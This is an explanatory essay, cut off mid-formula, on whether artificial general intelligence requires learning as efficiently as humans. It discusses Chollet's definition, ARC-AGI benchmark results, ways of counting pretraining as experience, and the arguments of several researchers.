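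The priors a solver needs are the concepts of an object and of one thing being inside another. Its experience is the two demonstrations. A program that had memorized which cells turned yellow would do perfectly on the demonstrations but fail the test. Chollet uses "generalization difficulty" to mean the distance between that program and the general rule.

### What an ARC score leaves out

An ARC-AGI-1 score is the percentage of puzzles a system solves. Nobody measures the system's priors or divides the score by them. The score is therefore a good guide to learning efficiency only to the extent that the benchmark's design keeps priors and experience equal.

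The first big competition, in 2020, showed how this could go wrong. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. As *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) explains, the top two programs each had a fixed list of handwritten grid operations. They searched for a sequence of operations that turned the first grid in each example pair into the second, then applied that sequence to the test grid. The second-place program had 50 operations. The winner wrote that the winning solution did not seem to bring "us closer to AGI".

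Chollet's formula leads to the same conclusion, because much of the solution was in the hand-written operations, which count as priors. But a puzzle solved this way added as much to the ARC score as one solved by understanding it. Together, the programs in that year's competition solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by variations of this method. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half of the puzzles might be vulnerable to exhaustive search.

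They list other weaknesses. There was no official human score under consistent conditions, although two testers had scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles and outside researchers had studied how people did on the public ones. The test was also too easy to distinguish very able people from one another. The organizers used the same 100 hidden puzzles from 2020 to 2024 and had disclosed an estimated 10,000 scores on them. Each score gave competitors a small hint about which changes to their programs helped.

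In 2019, Chollet presented ARC as a work in progress and admitted several problems with it. He had no measure of how much generalization each puzzle required. He hadn't established that doing well on ARC predicted anything outside it, and he thought the puzzles might not represent Core Knowledge very well.

A low score on ARC was still informative. Untrained people could solve nearly all the puzzles, but programs could not, even with every advantage their developers could think of. Inequality in priors explains a machine's success on ARC much better than its failure, at least when the developers have supplied the relevant knowledge.

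But ARC-AGI-1 did not directly measure how much experience people and machines needed to reach the same skill. All test-takers got the same demonstrations, and some succeeded while others failed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) predicted that the scoring of ARC-AGI-3, the later test made of games, would allow a formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency "for the first time".

### From a scale to a cutoff

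Chollet's formula produces a number but doesn't specify how high it must be for a system to be an AGI. ARC Prize's definition of AGI adds a cutoff at the human level. The organisation's web page then introduces Chollet's 2019 definition with the words "More formally", but that definition only formalises what intelligence is and doesn't mention matching anybody.

Readers of the paper often take the same step. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of the field, attributes to Chollet the view that an AGI can acquire new skills at least as well as a human. The survey itself uses a different standard, and counts a system as an AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Both standards are compatible with measuring intelligence on a scale.

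ARC Prize uses people as the reference point because the human mind is "our only existence proof of general intelligence". This is a good reason to think that human learning efficiency is enough for general intelligence, but a poor one for thinking that anything less is too little. If the only aeroplane anyone had ever seen flew at 800 kilometres an hour, it would prove that 800 was fast enough to fly, but not that 700 was too slow. To justify the cutoff, someone would need to show that an important ability appears only at about the human level. ARC Prize does say that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation, and that general learning ability is a prerequisite for speeding innovation up, but the amount of learning ability required might be less than people have, or more.

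*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to any human standard because people vary too much to provide a single reference point. It adds that humans aren't fully general, because their abilities are adapted to a narrow range of tasks. Chollet can accept the second point, since he chose a human-like scope for that reason. Variation between people is a bigger problem for a strict cutoff between AGI and non-AGI, which has to fall somewhere within the human range. A scale can mark the whole range as human, though systems near its edges will be hard to classify.

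There is also a direct conflict between Chollet's formula and the learning-gap criterion. The formula takes an average over tasks. Suppose the scope contains two equally valuable tasks, and a person scores 1.5 on each. A machine scores 0.6 on one and 3.0 on the other. The machine's average is 1.8 and the person's is 1.5, so on Chollet's definition the machine is more intelligent over that scope. Under the learning-gap criterion it still isn't an AGI, if its lower score on the first task is due to needing more experience than the person did. (Halving the value of the second task would put the person ahead again, with an average of 1.125 against 1.05.)

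ARC Prize avoids the conflict because its definition in *ARC-AGI-3* covers every skill that a person can learn, and a high average isn't enough to meet it. Chollet's 2019 formula supports the weaker conclusion that a low score on one task makes a system less likely to be as intelligent as a person overall, because it lowers the system's average. How much less likely depends on how many other tasks there are and how well the system does on them.

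## 2020 to 2025: pretrained models, and how much past training should count

In 2020, a year after Chollet published his definition, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that made it much harder to say how much experience a machine had used to learn something. The paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), begins by noting that people can usually do a new language task after a few examples or a simple instruction, which most language systems of the time could not. Developers had to train those systems further on data made for the task. GPT-3 could often do a new task from a few examples typed into its input. This was in-context learning, since none of the model's 175 billion parameters changed.

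If only the examples in the input count, GPT-3 learned such tasks from about as few examples as a person would need. But it had already been trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) cites an estimate by Hart and Risley that the average young American child hears around 6 million words a year. If a token is worth about three-quarters of a word, a child would need 37,500 years to hear as much language as GPT-3 was trained on.

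It is also unclear how much the examples teach the model. Suppose a user types in three film reviews labelled "good" or "bad", followed by a fourth without a label. The model was already trained on thousands of reviews in pretraining, so the three examples may teach it nothing about classifying reviews and only indicate which of its existing abilities the user wants it to use.

### Three ways to count

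One option is a *full count*, which counts all of pretraining as experience. This fits Chollet's complaint that developers can raise a system's skill by training it on more data. But a full count also has to include people's childhoods, and it ignores that a developer pretrains a model once and then uses it for many tasks. Divided among a million later tasks, GPT-3's pretraining comes to 300,000 tokens per task, or two or three novels. Counting every word also includes more than Chollet's formula does, since most of the text GPT-3 was trained on is irrelevant to any particular puzzle.

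A *matched count* treats pretraining as the machine's counterpart of evolution and childhood, and counts only the training that has no human equivalent. Kamradt would presumably disagree, since he told Scientific American that people don't really have training data, "other than a few evolutionary priors". The size of the human genome gives his view some support. Its roughly 3 billion letters would fit in less than a gigabyte, while GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so evolution can't pass on nearly as much detail as pretraining can. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that genome, and it's hard to see why none of that should count.

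The third option is a *task-only count*, which starts when the learner meets the new task. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) uses this count, treating the demonstrations in a grid puzzle as the experience and the rule as the skill. This is by far the easiest count to carry out, but it is only informative if the task is new, because any practice a developer moves into pretraining is not counted.

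In this invented example, who learned faster depends on how much past training counts. Mina, who is 25, and a language model both learn the code that a museum uses to catalogue its buttons. Each studies worked examples until they can code 95% of new buttons correctly. Mina needs 40 examples and the model needs 10. Mina has heard about 150 million words in her life. The model has read 200 billion, and its developer has also given it 5,000 practice examples from other museums' codes, which Mina has never seen.

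| Count | Mina | The model | Who needed less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 150 million words, 40 examples | 200 billion words, 5,010 examples | Mina, by about 1,300 times in words |
| Matched | 40 examples | 5,010 examples | Mina, by about 125 times |
| Task-only | 40 examples | 10 examples | The model, by 4 times |

If the developer had skipped the 5,000 practice examples, the matched count would favour the model as well. So two people could agree on every fact about Mina and the model and still disagree about whether humans have a learning advantage.

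How much past training to count depends on the question. A researcher who asks whether engineers have found a learning method as good as the brain's needs to count all of it, or nearly all. But AGI is usually a claim about what a finished system can handle. For that purpose, it seems more reasonable to start counting when the task begins, and to focus on making sure the task is new.

### A child's ration of words

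Researchers can also limit a model's past training instead of arguing about how to count it. Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited teams to train language models from scratch on roughly the amount of language that a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. At Hart and Risley's rate, a child would hear 100 million words in just under 17 years and 10 million in about 20 months. Developers train ordinary large models on trillions of words.

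The usual test of grammar uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" and "The keys to the cabinet is rusty". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. In May 2026 the best English score on the challenge's leaderboard was 80.75%, from a model in the 100-million-word track, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

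*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the best models from several years of this work. It found that models trained on realistic amounts of language generally do worse than people on tests of syntax. Training on text that resembles what children hear had mixed effects. Ordering the text by hand from simple to complex didn't reliably help, but basing the order on the model's progress helped.

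This gap favours humans with the number of words roughly equal, but the comparison is still uneven. Models go through the same text several times. The 2026 rules allow a model with a corpus of 100 million words to process a billion words in total (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). The organizers of the early editions set no limit on repeats, and argued that people also go on learning from their memories of what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues object that the organizers gave no justification for this. The challenge does not limit computation either (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). In the second edition, only about 10% of the winning model's text was speech directed at children.

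Other differences favour the child, who can see what people are pointing at and gets an answer when she says something. She may also be born with some knowledge of grammar, as the linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued. The remaining gap could come from evolution, the senses or a better way of learning, and the BabyLM results don't yet distinguish between these. They show that a model can choose the right sentence about four times out of five after training on less than a thousandth as much text as GPT-3. Most of the text used to train large models must therefore contribute to something other than basic grammar.

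### The grid puzzles, from GPT-3 to o3

ARC-AGI-1 could test whether in-context learning was really learning, since every puzzle was supposed to need a new rule. GPT-3 scored 0%. Over the next four years developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, and in 2024 GPT-4o scored 5%. The best score by any method in early 2024 was about 34%.

Chollet's explanation, in ARC Prize's post on o3, was that language models work by "memorize, fetch, apply". On this view, a model stores millions of small programs and retrieves the one that the input calls for. It can look like a fast learner on a task that resembles its training data, but fail when no stored program fits. The scores fit this explanation well. The format may also have lowered them, because the models received each grid as rows of digits, and people would also do worse if the puzzles were read to them over the telephone.

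Scores rose quickly once systems began adapting to each puzzle. In the 2024 competition one team reached 55.5% but kept its code private, so the prize went to another team with 53.5%. The leading teams used methods such as *test-time training*, which briefly retrains the model on each puzzle's demonstrations. In December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a *reasoning model*, which produces a long chain of intermediate text before it answers. Its cheaper setting, which made 6 attempts at each puzzle, scored 75.7%. A setting with 1,024 attempts and 172 times the computation scored 87.5%, at about $4,560 and 14 minutes per puzzle. It produced 57 million tokens per puzzle, about as much language as a child hears in seven years.

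*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which the average person got 64% on the public puzzles, which are somewhat easier. The 57 million tokens were computation rather than experience, so if only experience on the task counts, o3 saw the same few demonstrations as a person, and it did better than most people.

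The matched count is less clear. OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it helped. Most people have never seen an ARC puzzle, so the training seems to be an advantage that should count against o3. But according to *ARC Prize 2025*, the training puzzles are meant to expose solvers to the Core Knowledge they need. People have acquired that knowledge by about the age of four. Training on 300 puzzles might be a crude way of giving o3 what a young child already knows, or it might be practice for this particular test.

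CompressARC, a network by Liao and Gu, has only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It starts afresh on each puzzle and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone, so all it has to work with is the puzzle and whatever its designers built in. It solves 20% of the public evaluation set, four times GPT-4o's score, which shows that a system can find ARC rules without extensive reading. But it solves far fewer puzzles than people do, and a measure that counts all past training is a poor guide to intelligence if it ignores that difference.

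### Easy for people, hard for AI

Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough but said it was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Even at the expensive setting, it missed about 9% of the public puzzles. In the same post for ARC Prize, he gave a practical test for AGI. He said it will have arrived when it is "simply impossible" to come up with tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

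Chollet's test avoids the problem of counting pretraining. A machine passes if nobody can find a task that is easy for people but too hard for the machine, whether it was trained on the whole internet or reasoned at length about one puzzle. The test is therefore a different criterion from the learning gap, although ARC Prize tends to use them together. A machine could pass the test and still look very inefficient if all its training were counted. It could also fail for reasons that have little to do with learning, such as poor visual perception.

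Chollet predicted that people would, for a while, keep finding tasks that are easy for humans but hard for AI. Early trials suggested that o3 might score under 30% on the next version of ARC, even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would score over 95%. That version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 with the same format but larger grids, more objects and several rules at once. In one puzzle, the solver places objects one after another, and each object's position depends on where the last one went.

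ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, who were paid $115 to $150 plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. It kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved some or all of it within two attempts. On the final set, people succeeded in 66% of their attempts at a test grid. Kamradt described this as the average person's score, but it gives more weight to faster solvers, who made more attempts and, as Chollet and colleagues found, also tended to be more accurate. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, put the average individual's score at 60%.

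The size of the gap on ARC-AGI-2 is also a bad estimate of the gap on tasks in general, because of how ARC Prize selected the puzzles. Before it discarded any, people had succeeded in 62% of attempts. The designers had also tried to exclude puzzles that a program could solve by exhaustive search. This selection is fine if the purpose is to find one kind of task that people learn more easily, which is all the disproof claim requires.

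At first the gap was very large. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, a different model from the one it had shown the previous December, scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues regard anything below 5% as noise. The winner of the 2025 competition reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per puzzle, using a large amount of synthetic practice data. By December, ARC Prize (2025) had verified scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Without Poetiq's software, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%.

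Two months later Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, according to Vahdati and colleagues. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 96%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% at $1.88 per puzzle. Claude's score beat o3's best at about 1/2,400 of the cost, and it cost less than the roughly $5 that ARC Prize had paid people. Groups of people could still solve every puzzle between them, but ARC puzzles were no longer an example of a format that ordinary individuals learned better than machines.

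ARC Prize was already doing so. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* quoted Chollet's test and concluded that AGI had not arrived, while ARC Prize's staff prepared a third version of its benchmark. Making a new version is consistent with Chollet's test, though it invites the complaint that the benchmarks keep being replaced.

### Whether a correct answer shows a new skill

The task-only count assumes that the puzzles are new to the machine, but there are signs that the format had become familiar. While ARC Prize was checking Gemini 3's results, it noticed that the model's reasoning referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those digits, but the input mentioned neither colours nor ARC. The model must have been trained on plenty of ARC data. ARC Prize couldn't say how much this helped, or whether it was deliberate.

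Beger and colleagues tried to measure the effect by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" while leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Over two runs, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 79% to 65% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers call these experiments preliminary. The drop suggests that some of the model's skill depended on the familiar encoding, but it kept most of its score on ARC-AGI-1. People also got worse at a video game when Dubey and colleagues disguised it, and nobody took that as a sign that people couldn't learn.

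The main part of the study looked at whether models find the rule the puzzle's designer intended. It used 480 simple puzzles from ConceptARC, each built around a concept such as "inside and outside", and models had to give the rule as well as the answer. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the least frequent values, put them in numerical order and take the second smallest. This fitted all the demonstrations and gave the right answer, but it relied on the arbitrary numbers that stand for colours.

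With the puzzles as text, o3 got 76% of the answers right and people got 73%. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The 7% could be somewhat too low, since the researchers couldn't classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct answers. A few demonstrations always fit many rules, so an unintended rule isn't necessarily a mistake. But a rule about colour numbers will usually stop working sooner than a rule about the middle, which matters if a skill has to carry over to the next case.

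When the researchers showed the puzzles as images, o3 produced the right grid 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time. It often learned the rule but failed to draw the answer. By Chollet's test, this task is easy for people and hard for AI, but much of the difficulty lies outside learning.

PotARCin goes further and checks what else a model can do with a rule. Beger, Yi and Mitchell took the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and used programs that can generate fresh examples of each puzzle and check any answer. After seeing the usual demonstrations, a model has to do five things, each in a separate session:

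- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new examples follows the rule, and get all five right
- make up a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

They also made 50 new puzzles, P-ARC, which no model could have seen. The table gives the percentage of puzzles on which each model produced the usual answer grid and the percentage on which it passed all five other tasks.

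| Model | ARC-AGI-1, usual answer | ARC-AGI-1, all five | P-ARC, usual answer | P-ARC, all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 17 | 2 |

Part of the drop is expected because someone who passes each of five independent tasks 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time. GPT-5.4 passed the separate tasks on 74% to 85% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. If the tasks were independent, it would have passed all of them on 34% of the puzzles, but it passed all of them more often than that. The researchers also ran the models at low reasoning effort to save money. Claude's score fell from 37.6% to 21.8% when they turned its reasoning off, so more effort might have raised the scores.

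Other results are harder to explain away. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and tested it on ten new sets of tasks for each. It failed at least one set on 15 of the 20. They also found that when a model had written a correct program, its wrong answers on other tasks agreed with the program only 21% of the time. This figure is weak evidence, because a correct program will disagree with most wrong answers. The error rates are more informative, and they show that GPT-5.4 could state a rule exactly and still not use it reliably. After writing a correct program for a puzzle, it made up an invalid example 18% of the time and failed to work backwards 13% of the time.

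This shows that a right answer on ARC can come from a partial or fragile skill. It doesn't show a learning gap, because Beger, Yi and Mitchell didn't formally test people. Their colleagues checked that the new puzzles were solvable in the usual way, but nobody measured how many people could do all five tasks, and most people can't write a program for any rule.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested consistency more simply. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids instead of one or two. Their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid on 93% of puzzles but all ten on only 23%. They used only models that anyone can download, which are not the strongest, and they did not test people. A person who understood every rule but made careless mistakes on 10% of grids would solve all ten on only 35% of puzzles.

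They also found some evidence that models form general ideas. Inside Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar patterns of activity even when the grids looked quite different. It is not yet known whether the model uses these patterns to solve the puzzles.

For comparison, Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the same puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58%, well ahead of every pretrained model in the study. It was trained on 38,400 pairs of grids in total, which is far less data than any of the language models had used if all past training counts, but eight times as much if only data from the task counts.

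## From 2023: the case that AGI need not learn as fast as humans

However one counts experience, learning speed matters here only if it has some bearing on what AGI is. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, concluded that language models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They did so without comparing how fast models and people learn. They likened the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by today's standards but already general-purpose.

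They say the models are general in their topics, tasks, kinds of input and languages, and in their ability to learn a new task from a description or a few examples. They call this in-context learning "an especially meaningful meta-task", because it extends a model's range from what was in its training data to anything a user can describe. A system that couldn't learn at all would therefore do badly by their standard. But they set no minimum speed for learning, and they prefer a scorecard with many entries to a single yes or no.

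In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a comment in *Nature* that current language models are AGI. A commenter on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a page on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, quotes their answer to the objection that children learn concepts from few examples while models need vast amounts of data. They write that a difference in learning efficiency "does not necessarily mean a different level of intelligence". They point out that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who took a year.

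Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the university, reports that they regard speed and efficiency as possible results of general intelligence rather than part of it. They also think that people who demand instant learning from a machine ask more of it than of one another. That is true, but the learning-gap criterion requires only that a machine learn as efficiently as people do.

### A skill and its history

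The chess masters are like the two speakers of Icelandic, whose equal skill didn't mean that they would learn the next language equally fast. But the San Diego researchers claim only that slower learning doesn't *necessarily* mean less intelligence. If so, slower learning than humans can't prove that a system isn't AGI, but it could still be evidence that it isn't.

People's intuitions conflict here partly because they use the word "intelligent" for two different things. Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observes that we call a child intelligent because she can learn, and a senior expert intelligent because he can solve hard problems. The expert could still solve them if he lost the ability to learn. In machine learning, learning and performing can be separate stages, since developers first train a system and then run it. So AGI could mean a general learner or a general performer,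 and ordinary usage doesn't settle which.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject any requirement about how a system has to work inside. They argue that if a system passes a good test, its construction shouldn't count against it, and if passing isn't enough, critics should improve the test. This is a reasonable objection to a full count of experience, which penalizes a finished system for everything it read beforehand. It is a much weaker objection to a task-only count, because the number of moves a player needs to learn an unfamiliar game is part of the player's behaviour, and a tester can observe it without knowing the player's past. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves approve of tests that introduce unfamiliar ideas and check whether the test-taker can apply them on the spot.

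On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gave a well-known reply to the view that only performance matters. He argued that a large enough look-up table could handle any task that people carry out at a keyboard, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. This argument doesn't support requiring fast learning in particular. A table with a sensible response to every possible conversation would also have responses for conversations in which someone teaches it a new game, so it would seem to learn the game as quickly as a person. To rule it out, an evaluator would have to count what the table contained at the start, as Chollet's formula does.

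Maudlin's other, more useful point is that knowing where a system came from affects what we can infer from its behaviour. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance whether something in a grocery store is real fruit, but they would have to look harder if many people were making convincing imitations. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig similarly say that when a person passes a law exam, we assume she can handle related questions, whereas a model's developers may have tuned it to that type of exam. A system's history can therefore be evidence about what else it can do, even if it has no place in the definition of AGI.

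In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a related argument against the *Nature* comment. They describe a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed on the final rating, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people became less confident and the models tended not to. Quattrociocchi et al. also argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations.

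If they are right about the history, adaptability was part of the idea of AGI from the beginning, but that doesn't tell us how fast an AGI has to adapt. They also cite Legg and Hutter's definition in support. That definition fits poorly with an argument that behaviour isn't enough, because Legg and Hutter would have accepted a giant table of answers as intelligent.

### When there is little left to learn

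Someone who already speaks forty languages will seldom need to learn another in a hurry. Developers can similarly train a model in advance on most of what it will meet. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference. (At 10 trillion tokens it would be 50,000-fold.)

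He also explains why AI companies can afford such inefficient training. If a human programmer had to read all the public code on GitHub to become competent, nobody would pay for the training, because it would take longer than a career and the programmer could then work on only one project at a time. With enough computing power, a company can train a model on that code quickly and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

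This point is mainly about money. If a system starts work with roughly the breadth of human intelligence, the expense of acquiring that breadth doesn't make the system less general.

The usual reply is that developers can't train a model for situations nobody has foreseen. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes learning as vital for adapting to new situations and includes it among the abilities an AGI should have. The kinds it lists include forming concepts, learning from reward and punishment, and learning by watching others. Dwarkesh Patel agrees that some jobs involve daily problems far from anything in the training data, and thinks software engineering is one of them.

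How much slow learning matters depends on whether the new situations repeat. Suppose a bookkeeping program needs 200 examples to learn a new tax form, and a human bookkeeper needs two. If firms file the form a million times a year, 200 failed attempts matter little, especially if every copy of the program can share what one copy has learned. But if a new bridge starts to sway in a way that no bridge has swayed before, the engineers have only one example and should act without waiting for more.

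So an AGI would need to handle some new situations after very little experience, but that doesn't mean it would need to manage with as little as people do. If the bookkeeping program needed three tax forms instead of 200, the human would still learn from less experience, and the learning-gap criterion would still exclude the program, even though hardly any of its users would notice the difference.

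Patel says AI companies plan to automate AI research, then have the automated researchers work out how to make AI learn from less data. He leaves open whether slow learners could do this. If they could, the criterion would exclude a system capable of inventing AGI.

### One task is enough

Under the learning-gap criterion, a system is not AGI if people can learn even one task from less experience than it needs. With enough tasks to choose from, there may always be such a task. Suppose a machine has only a 1% chance of learning any given task less efficiently than people, and that the tasks are independent. The chance that it learns all of 500 tasks at least as efficiently as people is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

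*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that evolution fitted people closely to the skills they needed to survive. People find walking easy and chess hard, while for computers it is the other way round, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a good program. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, conclude that human intelligence isn't really general, but seems general to us because we can't perceive our blind spots.

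By the same rule, people wouldn't be general either. A program can store 10,000 telephone numbers after reading them once, which no ordinary person can do, and under the rule one task that machines learn from less experience is enough to show that a learner isn't general. LeCun would presumably accept that conclusion, but ARC Prize couldn't, because the human mind is its one example of general intelligence.

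Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that Yann LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers their public dispute. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree. But he called the brain extremely general, because in theory an architecture like the brain's can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data.

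But this is a poor defence of the learning-gap criterion. If people are general because they could learn anything eventually, so is a machine that could do the same, however slowly it learns. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Those limits make speed relevant again, but they also count against the claim that people are general.

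Defenders of the criterion can avoid the problem by restricting the tasks. ARC Prize considers only skills that people can acquire, which excludes memorizing telephone directories. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as circular, since it defines generality in human terms and then treats humans as the model of generality. The remaining tasks also include walking and recognizing faces, which evolution prepared us for.

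ARC Prize's tests are even narrower because they require only Core Knowledge, which is also the knowledge people are most likely to have gotten from evolution. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition built so closely around one class of puzzles may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

The other option is to tolerate some gaps. ARC Prize defines AGI strictly, but its report *ARC-AGI-3* counts the test as beaten when a system matches human efficiency on average across the private games, rather than on every one. Performance-based definitions often allow gaps too. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) requires human-level ability at "most tasks", and the *Nature* comment requires it at almost all cognitive tasks.

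Someone then has to decide how large the tolerance should be and what counts as a separate task. Twenty variants of noughts and crosses could be twenty tasks or one. Once the rule allows exceptions, a single gap counts toward the limit but can't by itself show that a system is not AGI.

### Why human speed?

Even if an AGI has to learn at some minimum speed, human speed might be the wrong minimum. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Chollet that the goal should be a system that adapts quickly to new tasks. They think so partly because testers can measure adaptation time, whereas a list of things an AI should be able to do never ends. But they reject Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress against people. They argue that systems can surpass people without imitating them, through methods such as self-play, and that human benchmarks keep attention on human tasks.

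Yet people also appear in Goldfeder and colleagues' definition of their goal, which requires a system to be able to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do. And having given up human learning speed as a standard, they don't propose another minimum. Researchers could use their measure to rank systems by how fast they adapt, but they couldn't use it to decide which ones are AGI. (This may not bother Goldfeder and colleagues, who want the field to stop aiming for AGI.)

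Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, object to defining good reasoning as human-like efficiency, because efficiency doesn't show what a system has learned. They compare two systems that fail at first and later reach the same correct answer. One works out why its first idea failed and fixes that part, while the other keeps generating new candidates until one succeeds. Counting attempts wouldn't distinguish them if both took the same number.

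Kim and Kim would instead change the task and see how the system responds. If a tester recolours a grid puzzle but keeps the rule, the system should still apply that rule. If the tester changes the rule, the system's answers should change to match. Learning as fast as a person is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass this test.

Joseph Chen, who is not one of the *Nature* researchers, wants the terms in a definition of intelligence to mean the same thing for people and machines. "Learn well" may not meet that standard. "Memory" has the same problem, since an engineer can add more of it to a machine but not to a person.

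The best argument for using people as the standard is that they are the one example of general intelligence nearly everyone accepts. The San Diego researchers also call humans paradigm examples. They say that a pocket calculator is clearly not generally intelligent and that any exact threshold between the two is arbitrary. This agreement about humans is a good reason to compare machines with people and to be suspicious of a machine that falls far behind.

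But a single example of general intelligence, like a single aeroplane, doesn't show which of its features are essential. The San Diego researchers argue that general intelligence doesn't require physical ability, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Slow human learners are a similar example, up to a point. A woman who takes three times as long as her friends to learn a card game doesn't lack general intelligence, but a machine that needed a thousand times as long would be far slower than anyone we could compare it with.

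An arbitrary threshold can still be useful. Many countries let people vote at 18, although people's judgement doesn't suddenly improve at that age. ARC Prize can reasonably choose human learning speed as a target because people understand it and testers can measure it. But a system that falls just short of the target may be no less generally intelligent than one that just reaches it.

### How much a gap should change someone's mind

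Someone who accepts all these objections can still treat a learning gap as evidence that a system is not AGI. The strength of that evidence depends on how often an AGI would show such a gap.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular system is AGI, and expects to see a gap in 90% of systems that are not AGI. Let *p* be the chance of seeing a gap if the system is AGI. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is AGI after the observer sees a gap is

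0.3*p* / (0.3*p* + 0.7 × 0.9).

The table also gives the probability if the observer looks for a gap and doesn't find one.

| Chance that an AGI would show a gap (*p*) | Probability of AGI after finding a gap | Probability of AGI after finding none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 81% |
| 20% | 9% | 77% |
| 60% | 22% | 63% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

Even in the top row, where a gap rules out AGI, finding no gap doesn't prove that a system is AGI, because 10% of non-AGI systems would also have none. If a gap is equally common among AGI and non-AGI systems, checking for one doesn't help determine whether a system is AGI.

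The objections are mostly reasons to think that *p* is well above zero. For the gap in training data, it could be close to 100%, at least if developers can build an AGI with anything like current methods. Dwarkesh Patel explains why larger models wouldn't close this gap. He uses the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that researchers fitted to the results of many training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

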